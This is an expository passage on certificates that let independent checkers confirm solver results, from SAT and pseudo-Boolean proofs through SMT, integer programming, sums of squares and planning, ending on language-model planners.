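In 2013, the SAT Competition, an annual contest between solvers, began requiring proofs in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas. By 2020 it required them from every solver in its main track and had dropped an older kind of proof, which spelled out how to combine existing clauses to obtain each new one. According to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020), no recent participant had wanted to supply such proofs because they were too complicated to produce and too large.

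In SAT Competition 2025, a formula counted as unsolved if the checker ran out of time on its proof, and a solver was disqualified if it reported a formula known to be satisfiable as unsatisfiable (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*). The first rule gives developers a reason to produce proofs that are quick to check. Even so, the largest proofs at recent competitions were close to a terabyte, according to *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026).

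### Proofs that count

Clauses are a clumsy way to limit how many variables can be true. Unless the encoding adds extra variables, "at most 10 of these 20 variables are true" takes 167,960 clauses, one for every set of 11. Pseudo-Boolean solvers work with inequalities, treating true as 1 and false as 0, so they can express this limit as a single inequality stating that the sum of the 20 variables is at most 10.

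VeriPB is a proof format and checker for such constraints. Suppose that no two of a, b and c can both be true:

a + b ≤ 1, a + c ≤ 1, b + c ≤ 1

Adding the three inequalities gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives a + b + c ≤ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, the limit rounds down to 1. The proof lists these operations, and VeriPB repeats the arithmetic.

The same method can certify that a solution is optimal. If a solver minimizing an objective finds a solution with value 12, the proof records it and adds the constraint that the objective value is at most 11. Deriving a contradiction then shows that no solution has a lower value.

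VeriPB also has a more general version of the RAT step, which the documentation for the SAT Competition (2026) calls redundance-based strengthening. Instead of changing one variable, the proof can specify a substitution that changes many, such as exchanging two colors throughout a coloring problem. The checker confirms that this turns any solution that violates the new constraint into one that satisfies it, with an objective value that is no worse. A second rule, dominance-based strengthening, only requires the substitution to produce a solution that comes earlier in a chosen order. Applying the substitution once may not satisfy the new constraint, but repeating it eventually will, because there are only finitely many solutions. This rule makes it easier to certify symmetry breaking, in which a solver examines just one of several equivalent solutions. CakePB is a verified checker for these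 proofs.

Not every pseudo-Boolean solver produces proofs. In the 2025 competition for these solvers, the only check on some "unsatisfiable" answers was whether another solver had found a solution. The organizers warned on the results page *PB'25 competition* (2025) that such an answer "is not reliable".

### Pythagorean triples

In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) showed that the positive whole numbers cannot be divided into two parts so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². Such a division is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

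Their formula has a variable for each number, which encodes the part the number belongs to. Each triple gives two clauses, one requiring at least one member in the first part and the other requiring at least one in the second. Exchanging the two parts makes no difference, so they placed 2,520, the number that occurs most often, in the first part. The proof justifies this step using RAT.

They then used a method called cube-and-conquer. One solver repeatedly chose the variable whose values would simplify the formula most and split the formula into two cases, one for each value, until it had a million subproblems. It split each subproblem further, and an ordinary SAT solver solved the resulting cases. The work took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processor cores.

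The complete proof has three parts. The first justifies the changes to the original formula, the second refutes each of the million subproblems, and the third shows that the subproblems cover every possibility. The whole proof was almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 hours. It was still 14 terabytes when compressed, so Heule and colleagues instead published 68 gigabytes of instructions for splitting the problem. A reader could use these to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 hours and then check it. Szeider found the download link dead in August 2026.

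The computation gives some idea of why 7,825 is the limit. In every valid division of the smaller numbers with 2,520 in the first part, 5,180 and 5,865 are also in the first part, while 625 and 7,800 are in the second. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², 7,825 can't go in either part. But the proof that those four numbers must be placed this way still depends on the search.

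### Schur number five

Schur number five is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be colored with five colors so that no a, b and a + b all have the same color, where a and b may be equal. With two colors, the limit is 4. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

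Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, proved that the limit for five colors is 160. Finding a coloring of 160 numbers took less than a minute. Ruling out 161 was a larger computation than the one for Pythagorean triples:

| | Pythagorean triples | Schur number five |
|---|---|---|
| Subproblems | 1,000,000 | 10,330,615 |
| Splitting and solving | 4 processor-years | 14 processor-years |
| Size of proof | Almost 200 terabytes (DRAT) | 2,180 terabytes (compressed LRAT) |
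| Checking | About 2 processor-years | 36 processor-years |

Heule estimated that the Schur proof is about ten times as large as the Pythagorean triples proof in the same format. Checking took longer than solving because Heule first converted the proof to LRAT, which took 20.5 processor-years, and then ran a verified ACL2 checker, which took 15.6. Heule and colleagues had used an unverified checker for the Pythagorean triples proof, but a checker verified in Coq later confirmed it.

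The five colors can be exchanged in 120 ways, and justifying the choice of one took almost a million added clauses, but this part of the proof was only 35 megabytes. Heule did not verify the short C program that produced the original formula, and he used the standard Unix programs diff and cat to compare and join the results of the separate checks, so the trusted base includes all three programs.

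A related problem requires a and b to be different. Since the 1950s, mathematicians had conjectured that the limit for five colors in this version was 196. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) refutes this with a coloring of the numbers up to 207. A reader can confirm the coloring by checking 10,609 pairs of numbers, but proving that no coloring reaches 208 would require a very different certificate.

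### Checking while the solver runs

In 2016, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues expected that producing LRAT directly would slow solvers down considerably. The solver CaDiCaL now does it with little overhead, so a checker can process the proof while the solver is still writing it. *Happy Ending* (2024) used this to check its proof that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. CaDiCaL sent its proofs straight to the checker cake_lpr, so nobody had to store them.

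Szeider repeated the computation in 2026 and streamed all 174 terabytes of proofs, for 312,418 cases, into a checker in Lean. Every proof passed, but the proofs did not combine into a single Lean theorem because an early version of the software had recorded the results as axioms that contradict each other. Correcting the records would require solving all the cases again.

Szeider's later software did produce complete theorems for other problems. One is that any red and blue coloring of the numbers from 1 to 312 has 3 equally spaced red numbers or 18 equally spaced blue ones, and that 312 is the smallest number for which this is true. The solver took 4,045 hours of processor time and wrote 25.9 terabytes of proofs, and importing them took another 1,087 hours. Szeider also proved in Lean that the formula correctly expresses the problem, a step missing from the Schur proof. But the theorem relies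 on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, because the kernel alone would be too slow. No proof was stored, so anyone rechecking the theorem has to rerun the solver.

### Why SMT proofs are harder

An SMT solver usually contains a SAT solver. Suppose a formula states that a = b, that a has property p, and that b does not. The SAT solver represents these claims with three unrelated variables and makes all three claims true. A second component, the theory solver, detects the conflict and adds the clause "a ≠ b, or a does not have p, or b has p". Unit propagation then finds a contradiction.

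The added clause, called a theory lemma, is true because equal things have the same properties, but it would fail the RUP test. The certificate must therefore justify it in another way, and each theory needs its own rules. For linear arithmetic, the certificate can give a multiplier for each inequality so that the multiplied inequalities add up to a contradiction, such as 0 < 0. *Extending SMTCoq, a Certified Checker for SMT (Extended Abstract)* (2016) describes a system that divides a certificate among small checkers, one for each kind of reasoning and each proved correct.

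SMT solvers also simplify the formula before solving it. If the certificate doesn't cover these changes, it may refute a different formula from the one the user supplied. Quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists") add more steps to the certificate. The solver may use "for every n, f(n) > n" only for n = 3 and n = 8, and the certificate has to list those cases. The solver also introduces a name for the n in "there exists an n", and the checker must confirm that the name isn't already in use.

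RAT steps are unsafe in SMT proofs. Such a step may rely on changing "n > 0" from true to false while "n > 5" stays true. This may satisfy the clauses, but no number is greater than 5 without also being greater than 0.

### Alethe and cvc5's own format

Several SMT solvers can produce proofs in the Alethe format. Its syntax resembles the standard input language for these solvers, and each step names a rule and the earlier steps it uses. A step can be small enough to check directly, or so large that the checker has to fill in the details. *Alethe* (2021) describes how Isabelle can turn these proofs into ones that its own kernel accepts. This conversion sometimes fails, and the user then has to write a proof by hand.

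Carcara, a separate checker for Alethe, can break some of the large steps into smaller ones. *PICID* (2025), which uses Carcara to check results about neural networks, calls it mature and widely used but notes that it has not been formally verified. Carcara also skips some steps, so it can accept a proof without checking every part.

The solver cvc5 can produce Alethe proofs, but its own format, the Cooperating Proof Calculus (CPC), follows its internal reasoning more closely. Alethe's 2021 version covered quantifiers, linear arithmetic and functions with no fixed meaning. CPC has rules for further theories, including text strings. Its checker, Ethos, reads the rules from a separate file, much as Necula and Lee's checker read the constants that defined its logic. Developers can therefore extend CPC without changing Ethos, but an incorrect rule could make Ethos accept a false claim. If a proof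 contains steps that cvc5 could not justify, Ethos reports it as incomplete.

The annual competition for SMT solvers does not put the same pressure on developers to produce proofs as the SAT Competition does. The rules for SMT-COMP (2026) list five tracks, and none is for proofs.

### An equation with a solution

Researchers who test SMT solvers with automatically generated formulas have found dozens of errors that cause wrong answers, most of them in z3. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one that came to light while its developers were testing a verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which let people prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. One of cvc5's solvers for arithmetic modulo a prime reported that this equation had no solution:

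2u + v = 4

It has many solutions, including u = 2 and v = 0. The solver had read the left side as a two-digit binary number with the digits u and v, without checking that u and v were limited to 0 and 1. Such a number can be at most 3, so the solver answered "unsatisfiable". A verifier that relied on this answer could have approved a faulty program. The fix, which moved six lines of code so that the solver checks the limits on u and v first, became part of cvc5 on February 27, 2026. A complete proof would have exposed the error, because it would have needed a step showing that u and v could only be 0 or 1, and no valid step could show that.

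## Certificates of optimality and infeasibility

The multipliers that an SMT solver uses to refute a set of linear inequalities can also prove that a solution is the best possible. Consider this linear program, a problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

```
maximize     3x + 2y
subject to   x +  y ≤ 4
             x + 3y ≤ 6
             x      ≤ 3
             x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0
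```

The point x = 3, y = 1 satisfies every constraint and gives an objective value of 11. Doubling the first constraint and adding the third gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11, so no feasible point has a higher value. The certificate consists of the point (3, 1) and the multipliers 2, 0 and 1.

### Duality and Farkas's lemma

Other multipliers give weaker bounds. Tripling the first constraint gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12, and since y is not negative, 3x + 2y is also at most 12. In general, non-negative multipliers a, b and c prove a bound of 4a + 6b + 3c if the combined constraint contains at least 3x and at least 2y. Finding the lowest such bound is another linear program, called the dual:

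```
minimize     4a + 6b + 3c
subject to   a +  b + c ≥ 3
             a + 3b     ≥ 2
             a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0, c ≥ 0
```

By weak duality, the objective value of a feasible point in the original problem never exceeds the bound given by any feasible multipliers, so a checker that relies on those multipliers is sound. By strong duality, if the original problem has an optimal solution, so does the dual, and the two optimal values are equal, which makes the certificate format complete as well. The labels that proved the tennis players could form at most four pairs work the same way, with a multiplier of 1 for Ann and for each group of friends.

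A system of constraints may also have no solution at all, as in this example:

```
2x + y ≤  4
 x − y ≤ −3
−x     ≤ −1
```

Adding the first line, the second line and three times the third gives 0 ≤ −2. Farkas's lemma states that a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some non-negative multipliers produce such a contradiction. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) proves the lemma formally, including a version that allows infinite coefficients under certain conditions.

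Checking either kind of certificate takes one pass through the constraints. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the numbers.

### Floating-point answers

Most solvers use floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits, and they tolerate small violations of the constraints. The default tolerance in SCIP, an open-source solver, is one millionth. Suppose a factory can make up to 1,000,000 units if it is open (z = 1) and none if it is closed (z = 0). The usual constraint is "units ≤ 1,000,000 × z". A solver that accepts z = 0.000001 as zero can then return a plan in which a closed factory makes one unit.

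Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, rechecked each of SCIP's decisions to stop searching part of a problem. About 0.0002% of the decisions were wrong on a set of easy problems, and 0.005% on a set chosen for numerical difficulty. But a single wrong decision can make the final result wrong. On a problem whose optimal value is 200, SCIP made one wrong decision out of 7,414 and reported that there was no solution. On another, it reported a minimum of 83, although an exact solver proved that the minimum is at least 1,243,230.

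Even when a solver's answer is right, its floating-point multipliers may not reproduce the objective's coefficients exactly. Suppose a solver returns 1.9999, 0 and 1 for the first example. The combined constraint is 2.9999x + 1.9999y ≤ 10.9996, which is true, but its left side differs slightly from the objective. The value 10.9996 is therefore not a valid bound on the objective, which equals 11 at (3, 1).

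Exact solvers have several ways to repair such multipliers:

- Safe bounding covers the missing part with the limits on the variables. Here 0.0001x + 0.0001y is missing. Since x is at most 3 and y at most 2, this adds at most 0.0005, so 3x + 2y ≤ 11.0001. If x and y must be whole numbers, the bound rounds down to 11.
- Rational reconstruction replaces each multiplier with a nearby fraction that has a small denominator, such as 2 for 1.9999, and checks the sum exactly.
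- Exact factorization takes the constraints that the solver found to be tight, here x + y = 4 and x = 3, and solves them as equations in exact arithmetic.

If all of these fail, the solver can solve the linear program again in exact arithmetic, which is slow. Hoen and Gleixner needed to do this for only 2.9% of the decisions on the easy problems and 0.3% on the difficult ones. The share rose to 30% on the easy problems that had variables with no limits, because safe bounding fails when variables have no limits.

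### A search tree as a proof

Many problems require whole numbers, since nobody can open half a factory. Multipliers alone may then leave a gap. Szeider (2026), in *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers*, gives the example of minimizing 2x + 3y subject to 3x + 2y ≥ 4, where x and y must each be 0 or 1. The only solution is x = y = 1, with a value of 5. If fractions were allowed, x = 1 and y = ½ would give 3.5. Multipliers can prove that bound, and it rounds up to 4 because the objective is a whole number, but this is still short of 5. The solver therefore branches, treating y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1 as separate cases:

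| Line | Statement | Reason | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y ≤ 0 | Assumption | 1 |
| 2 | 0 ≤ −½ | 3/2 × (x ≤ 1) + 1/2 × (−3x − 2y ≤ −4) + line 1 | 1 |
| 3 | y ≥ 1 | Assumption | 3 |
| 4 | 2x + 3y ≥ 13/3 | 2/3 × (3x + 2y ≥ 4) + 5/3 × line 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2x + 3y ≥ 5 | Round up line 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 2x + 3y ≥ 5 | Either line 1 or line 3 must hold | None |

The first case is impossible and the second gives at least 5, so line 6 holds without any assumption. On harder problems, the solver branches repeatedly and produces a tree of cases. Each leaf needs either a contradiction or a bound at least as good as the best known solution.

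The table follows the VIPR format, which Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy introduced for such proofs in *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016). The format represents the tree as a list, so the checker can read it from start to finish. Its main rules allow adding multiples of constraints, rounding, making an assumption, and combining two cases.

Solvers also add cuts, inequalities that exclude fractional points but no whole-number solutions. VIPR needs no special rule for them, because a proof can derive simple cuts by combining constraints and rounding, as in VeriPB. For more complicated cuts, the proof can split into two cases, derive the cut in each, and combine the results.

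In Cheung and colleagues' tests on 39 easier problems, solving took 48 seconds on average and checking took 11.5. The certificates often contained steps that the final proof didn't use. In the most extreme case, removing these steps reduced a certificate from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes, because the bound was known at the start and the solver spent the rest of the run looking for a solution that matched it.

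### A tour of 85,900 cities

The traveling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In 1954 George Dantzig and two colleagues solved it for 49 cities in the United States and published multipliers that readers could check by hand. In 2005 and 2006 researchers solved a problem with 85,900 "cities" that came from chip design at Bell Laboratories (University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*). The computation took more than 136 years of processor time, so few people could have repeated it.

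Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009), in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, published a certificate containing the tour, a search tree, multipliers for each leaf, and 18,312 inequalities that every tour satisfies. One simple kind of inequality requires a tour to cross the boundary around any group of cities at least twice, which rules out separate loops. Before any branching, the multipliers gave a lower bound of about 142,381,678 on the length of any tour. The published tour's length is 142,382,641, and the search tree closed the remaining gap of 963.

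The certificate was 32.2 megabytes, or 8.1 when compressed, and the checker had 6,646 lines of C. Checking took 568.9 hours, or almost 24 days, of which the bounds at the leaves took only 70 seconds. Nearly all the rest went to 826 inequalities that matched no known pattern. The checker verified each of them by solving a smaller traveling-salesman problem. Applegate and colleagues could have stored proofs for these too, but the file would have been much larger.

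### The cost of exact solving today

SCIP can now solve integer problems exactly and write VIPR certificates. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) compares this exact mode with ordinary SCIP on MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of test problems, with a two-hour limit. Of the 350 runs that at least one version completed, ordinary SCIP completed 342 and the exact mode 161. On runs that both completed, the exact mode took 6.8 times as long. About half of that slowdown comes from features the exact mode lacks, since it took only 3.6 times as long as a version of ordinary SCIP without them. Writing and checking a certificate takes extra time, but no more than solving the problem does.

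Szeider's tool Vorc can produce certificates with a commercial solver that has no exact mode. It runs its own search, gets multipliers from the solver at each step, and turns them into fractions that it checks exactly. On 223 MIPLIB problems with a one-hour limit, Vorc certified 21 and exact SCIP certified 33. Only seven problems were the same, so together they certified 47.

The usual checker, viprchk, has no correctness proof. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) describes an invalid certificate that it accepted. Given another, for a problem with no solution, viprchk reported that it had successfully checked a solution that the certificate didn't contain. A checker verified in the proof assistant HOL4 is also available, but the SCIP report gives no running times for it. Szeider still lists a verified checker as a future improvement, so the HOL4 checker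 is probably not in wide use.

A checker also has to be given the right problem. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) points out that VIPR certifies only the problem written in the certificate file. For SCIP, this is a simplified problem, because SCIP first removes redundant constraints and variables in a step called presolving. SCIP separately checks that its solution satisfies the original constraints, but the proof that no better solution exists applies only to the simplified problem.

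For problems in which every variable is 0 or 1, SCIP's presolving library can record its changes in the VeriPB format. This makes presolving 27% to 54% slower, according to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024).

### Simplified problems from AI agents

*RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) certifies changes to a problem more generally, including changes made by AI agents. Its certificate shows how to turn any solution of either version into a solution of the other that is at least as good, so the two versions must have the same optimal value.

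In one of their examples, goods must pass through two links in a row, which cost 1 and 2 to open. An agent replaces the two decisions with one decision to open both for 3. The new version can't represent opening only one link, but doing that would waste money because nothing could get through. Closing the open link turns any such solution into a cheaper one.

The RPX checker accepted certificates for AI-made versions of all 240 problems in a newer MIPLIB benchmark set. In one case, the agent had reduced the number of nonzero coefficients from 27.3 million to 138,331. The median check took 0.3 seconds and the longest took 58 seconds, not counting the time needed to produce the certificates or solve the problems. The checker has 3,893 lines of code and no formal proof of correctness, but it rejected all 12,544 invalid certificates that Bai and colleagues prepared as a test.

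### Polynomials as sums of squares

Linear multipliers are not enough for polynomials, but squares can often take their place. The polynomial 2x² − 2xy + y² is never negative because

2x² − 2xy + y² = x² + (x − y)².

To prove that a polynomial p is never below a number t, the producer writes p − t as a sum of squares. A checker expands the sum and compares its coefficients with those of p − t. Such certificates are also useful for Lyapunov functions, which a later section describes.

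Finding the squares is a search for a suitable table of numbers, called a Gram matrix. For 1 + x² + x⁴, the matrix specifies how much each product of 1, x and x² contributes:

```
        1    x    x²
1     | 1    0    t |
x     | 0    s    0 |
x²    | t    0    1 |
```

The x² term comes from the two entries t and the entry s, so 2t + s must equal 1. The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, which here means s is at least 0 and t lies between −1 and 1. Any matrix that meets these conditions gives a sum of squares.

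Solvers for such problems normally use floating-point numbers. Suppose one returns t = 0.2 and s = 0.597, which give 0.997 instead of 1. *Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (2018) describes the standard repair, which rounds the entries to fractions and then moves to the nearest matrix with the right coefficients. Here this adds 0.001 to each of the three entries, so t = 0.201 and s = 0.598. The result is exact:

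1 + x² + x⁴ = (1 + 0.201x²)² + 0.598x² + 0.959599x⁴

*Sum-of-squares certificates for symmetric polynomials on the hypercube* (2026) uses the same approach to refute a conjecture of Etienne de Klerk and Monique Laurent. Its certificate for x₁x₂⋯x₈ + 11/1000 began as a numerical solution, but the final checks are exact.

The repair works when the numerical matrix is accurate and small changes keep it positive semidefinite. It can fail if t is the exact minimum of p. Then p − t is zero at the minimum, so every square must be zero there too, and even a tiny change to the matrix may break this condition. *Formal Proofs for Nonlinear Optimization* (2014) avoids the problem by computing the remaining error exactly and weakening the bound slightly to cover it, then checks in Coq that the resulting bound is valid. An exact optimum may not have a matrix with rational entries. *Exact semidefinite programming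 bounds for packing problems* (2020) notes that problems with rational coefficients can have solutions that require much more complicated algebraic numbers.

Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares at all. Theodore Motzkin published the first explicit example in 1967:

M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y²

M is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, which is x²y². Suppose M were a sum of squares of polynomials. Each polynomial would have degree at most 3. Setting y to 0 makes M equal to 1, so none of them could contain x, x² or x³ on its own, and the same argument with x set to 0 excludes powers of y. This leaves only constants and multiples of xy, x²y and xy². In the square of such a polynomial, x²y² can only come from squaring the xy term, so the coefficient of x²y² in the sum cannot be negative, but in M it is −3.

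M still has a certificate if the format allows a multiplier that is always positive:

(x² + y² + 1)M = (x²y − y)² + (xy² − x)² + (x²y² − 1)² + ¼(xy³ − x³y)² + ¾(xy³ + x³y − 2xy)²

Emil Artin proved in 1927 that every non-negative polynomial becomes a sum of squares when multiplied by some nonzero sum of squares. A certificate format that includes the multiplier can therefore cover every non-negative polynomial, but the multiplier may have a high degree, which can make the certificate very large and hard to find.

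## Valid plans and proofs that no plan exists

A planner takes a formal description of a starting situation, the available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The plan is a witness because anyone can check it by following the actions. But a planner may also report that no plan exists or that its plan is optimal, and those claims need longer certificates.

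In classical planning, a state is a list of the facts that are currently true. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Suppose a van and a parcel are both at a depot, and the goal is to have the parcel at a shop:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Van at depot, parcel at depot | Parcel in van | Parcel at depot |
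| Drive out | Van at depot | Van at shop | Van at depot |
| Drive back | Van at shop | Van at depot | Van at shop |
| Unload | Van at shop, parcel in van | Parcel at shop | Parcel in van |

"Load, drive out, unload" is a plan for this task.

### Checking a plan by simulation

A plan validator starts from the initial state and goes through the plan one action at a time. It confirms that each action's preconditions are true, then updates the list of facts. After the last action, it confirms that the goal is true. If the plan were "drive out, load, unload", the validator would reject it at the second step, because the van would no longer be at the depot.

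Most planners read tasks written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003) describes VAL, which became the standard validator for planning competitions. Entrants to one early competition produced more than 5,000 plans, too many to check by hand. Patrik Haslum later wrote a second validator, INVAL, because VAL, like other software, has bugs. The two could also disagree even if neither had a bug, since the definition of PDDL is ambiguous in places. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) pointed out that VAL's code is hard to compare with that definition because it is optimized for speed, and they built a formally verified validator for classical plans.

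Validation gets harder when actions take time and can overlap. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) uses the example of mending fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches. The validator must confirm that a match burns throughout each repair, so it has to check conditions during an action as well as at its start and end. It must also reject plans in which simultaneous actions interfere, such as two repairs by someone with only one free hand.

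Continuous change also makes plans harder to validate. If one pump fills a tank while another drains it, the tank may overflow at a moment when no action starts or ends, so the validator has to work out how the level changes over time and find its maximum. VAL can handle actions with continuous effects. Howey, Long and Fox consider continuous processes that affect one another and events outside the planner's control in *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events*.

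### A short task with a long plan

A validator's running time is roughly proportional to the length of the plan, but the plan can be exponentially longer than the task description. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player must move a stack of n discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

In the Tower of Hanoi with n discs, the largest disc can move only when the other n − 1 discs are stacked on the spare peg, and those discs must then move on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, this gives M(n) = 2^n − 1. A few hundred facts can describe the 30-disc puzzle, but its shortest plan has 1,073,741,823 moves. Each move takes very little work to check, but every extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

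### A set of states that no action can leave

Suppose the road from the depot to the shop is one-way, so the van cannot drive back. If the van starts at the shop and the parcel at the depot, no plan exists. A planner can't show this by listing actions. To discourage guessing, the organizers of a 2016 competition on unsolvable tasks disqualified a planner from a whole group of tasks if it falsely reported one of them as unsolvable.

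In *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017) introduced a certificate that is an inductive invariant of the task, meaning a set of states that contains the starting state but no goal state, and that no action can leave. In this example, the set can be all the states in which the van is not at the depot, the parcel is not in the van and the parcel is not at the shop. It contains the start but not the goal. Loading and driving out both require the van to be at the depot, and unloading requires the parcel to be in the van, so none of these actions is possible in the set. The same three conditions would still work if the van could also move 20 other parcels between the shop and a second town, even though more than a million states would then be reachable.

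The format is sound because a plan would have to leave the set, and complete because the set of all reachable states always qualifies when no plan exists. Writing down every reachable state is usually impractical, so the certificate describes the set with a formula. But testing whether one formula implies another can itself be a hard problem. Eriksson and colleagues therefore used formats for which the necessary tests are fast:

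- A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a flowchart that asks about the facts in a fixed order and merges identical parts.
- A Horn formula consists of clauses with at most one literal that is not negated.
- A 2-CNF formula consists of clauses with at most two literals.

The van's certificate fits all three. To check an action, the checker uses two copies of each fact, one for before the action and one for after. It confirms that whenever the state before the action is in the set, the state after it is too. This takes time polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate.

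A set may have a short description in one format and a very long one in another. For example, some planners find pairs of facts that can never be true together. A 2-CNF formula needs one clause per pair, but a BDD that covers all the pairs can be enormous. Some certificates are long in any format. Wang and Abdulaziz note that the worst cases are exponentially long unless NP equals PSPACE.

### Combining smaller sets

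The 2017 certificates were hard to combine if different parts of a planner needed different formats. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018) solved this in *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* with short proofs that sets of states are "dead", meaning that no plan can pass through any state in them. The union of two dead sets is dead, and so is any subset of a dead set. A set is also dead if it contains no goal state and every action from its states leads either back into the set or to a state already known to be dead. If the starting state is dead, the task has no plan.

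Suppose a van can leave a depot by two one-way roads. A planner uses a BDD to prove that all states on the first road are dead, and a Horn formula to prove the same for the second. No state at the depot is a goal state, and the van can leave only by these roads, so all states at the depot, including the start, are dead too. The checker tests the basic claims about each set separately, then confirms that each later step follows one of the rules. Other rules allow the same kind of reasoning backward from the goal.

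Eriksson and colleagues tested both kinds of certificate on 697 unsolvable tasks. Most of the planners used heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal and can sometimes show that the goal is unreachable. The planners had 30 minutes per task, and the checkers had four hours per certificate.

| Planner | Solved without certificates | 2017 certificates produced | 2017 certificates checked | 2018 proofs produced | 2018 proofs checked |
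|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic that ignores negative effects | 211 | 135 | 125 | 168 | 167 |
| Heuristic that groups similar states | 230 | 200 | 163 | 191 | 184 |
| Two heuristics combined | 204 | Not supported | Not supported | 199 | 195 |
| Search that learns from dead ends | 385 | Not supported | Not supported | 386 | 383 |

Producing a certificate added a lot of overhead for the first planner and almost none for the last. For the second planner, the newer proofs were often much smaller than the older certificates, with the most extreme case being 60 kilobytes compared with 19.2 gigabytes.

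The checker initially rejected some proofs from the last planner. Eriksson and colleagues found that the planner's code used a stronger heuristic than its published description stated, so the proofs had left out some of its reasoning. After they added the missing facts, the proofs passed.

For tasks with overlapping actions, modifying the planners to produce short certificates would take a lot of work. Wang and Abdulaziz instead translate the task into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. An existing program searches the network and, if the goal is unreachable, produces a certificate that a formally verified checker then checks. Because the certificate covers only the network, they also proved in Isabelle that the translation is correct. The program that prepares the task for translation remains unverified.

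### Proving that no plan is cheaper

A validator can add up the cost of a plan but cannot check whether a cheaper one exists. Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023), in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, tried two ways to certify that none does. The first adds a cost limit just below the cost of the plan and certifies that the new task is unsolvable. This can make an easy task very hard. With n lights, each with its own switch, a good planner finds the best way to turn them all on after examining n states. To show that n − 1 switches are not enough, the same method has to examine 2^n − 1 − n states, which is more than a billion for 30 lights.

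Their second method uses information from the planner's search to prove lower bounds on the cost of reaching the goal from various sets of states. Producing these certificates made planners about ten times slower on average. With a simple search, planners produced certificates for 88% of the tasks they could solve when not producing certificates, and the checker confirmed 98% of those certificates within four hours. With a heuristic, the shares were 82% and 86%. Every check that finished confirmed that the plan was optimal.

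Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, extend the inductive set to include costs. Suppose each action in the original van example costs 1. The plan "load, drive out, unload" costs 3, and the set below shows that no plan costs less:

| Parcel | Van | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| At depot | Anywhere | At least 0 |
| In van | At depot | At least 1 |
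| In van | At shop | At least 2 |
| At shop | Anywhere | At least 3 |

The starting state, with a cost of 0, fits the first row. From any row, taking an action and adding its cost leads to another row or back to the same one. For example, driving out with the parcel raises a cost of at least 1 to at least 2. The goal appears only in the last row, so reaching it costs at least 3.

The certificate contains a proof of each of these three claims in the pseudo-Boolean format described earlier. VAL checks the plan and its cost, and VeriPB checks the proofs. A separate program confirms that the constraints match the original task. Dold and colleagues showed how A*, a common search algorithm, can record these proofs as it runs. By their analysis, recording the proofs slows A* by at most a constant factor for the heuristics they studied, but they did not measure the slowdown.

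In June 2026 Dmitriy Traytel published *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, a machine-checked version of their argument in Isabelle. AI models wrote the formal proofs. Traytel guided two of them through the proof that the certificates are sound, and Claude Fable 5 did the rest with little help.

### Language models as planners

In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models could not plan on their own but could be useful alongside reliable checkers. They proposed a loop in which a model suggests a plan, the checkers point out its faults, and the model tries again.

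The models have since become much better at planning even without such feedback. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave several models 360 new tasks, including block stacking, parcel delivery and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each model had one attempt per task without help from other software, and VAL accepted or rejected its plan. Three conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. A second version of the test replaced all meaningful names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

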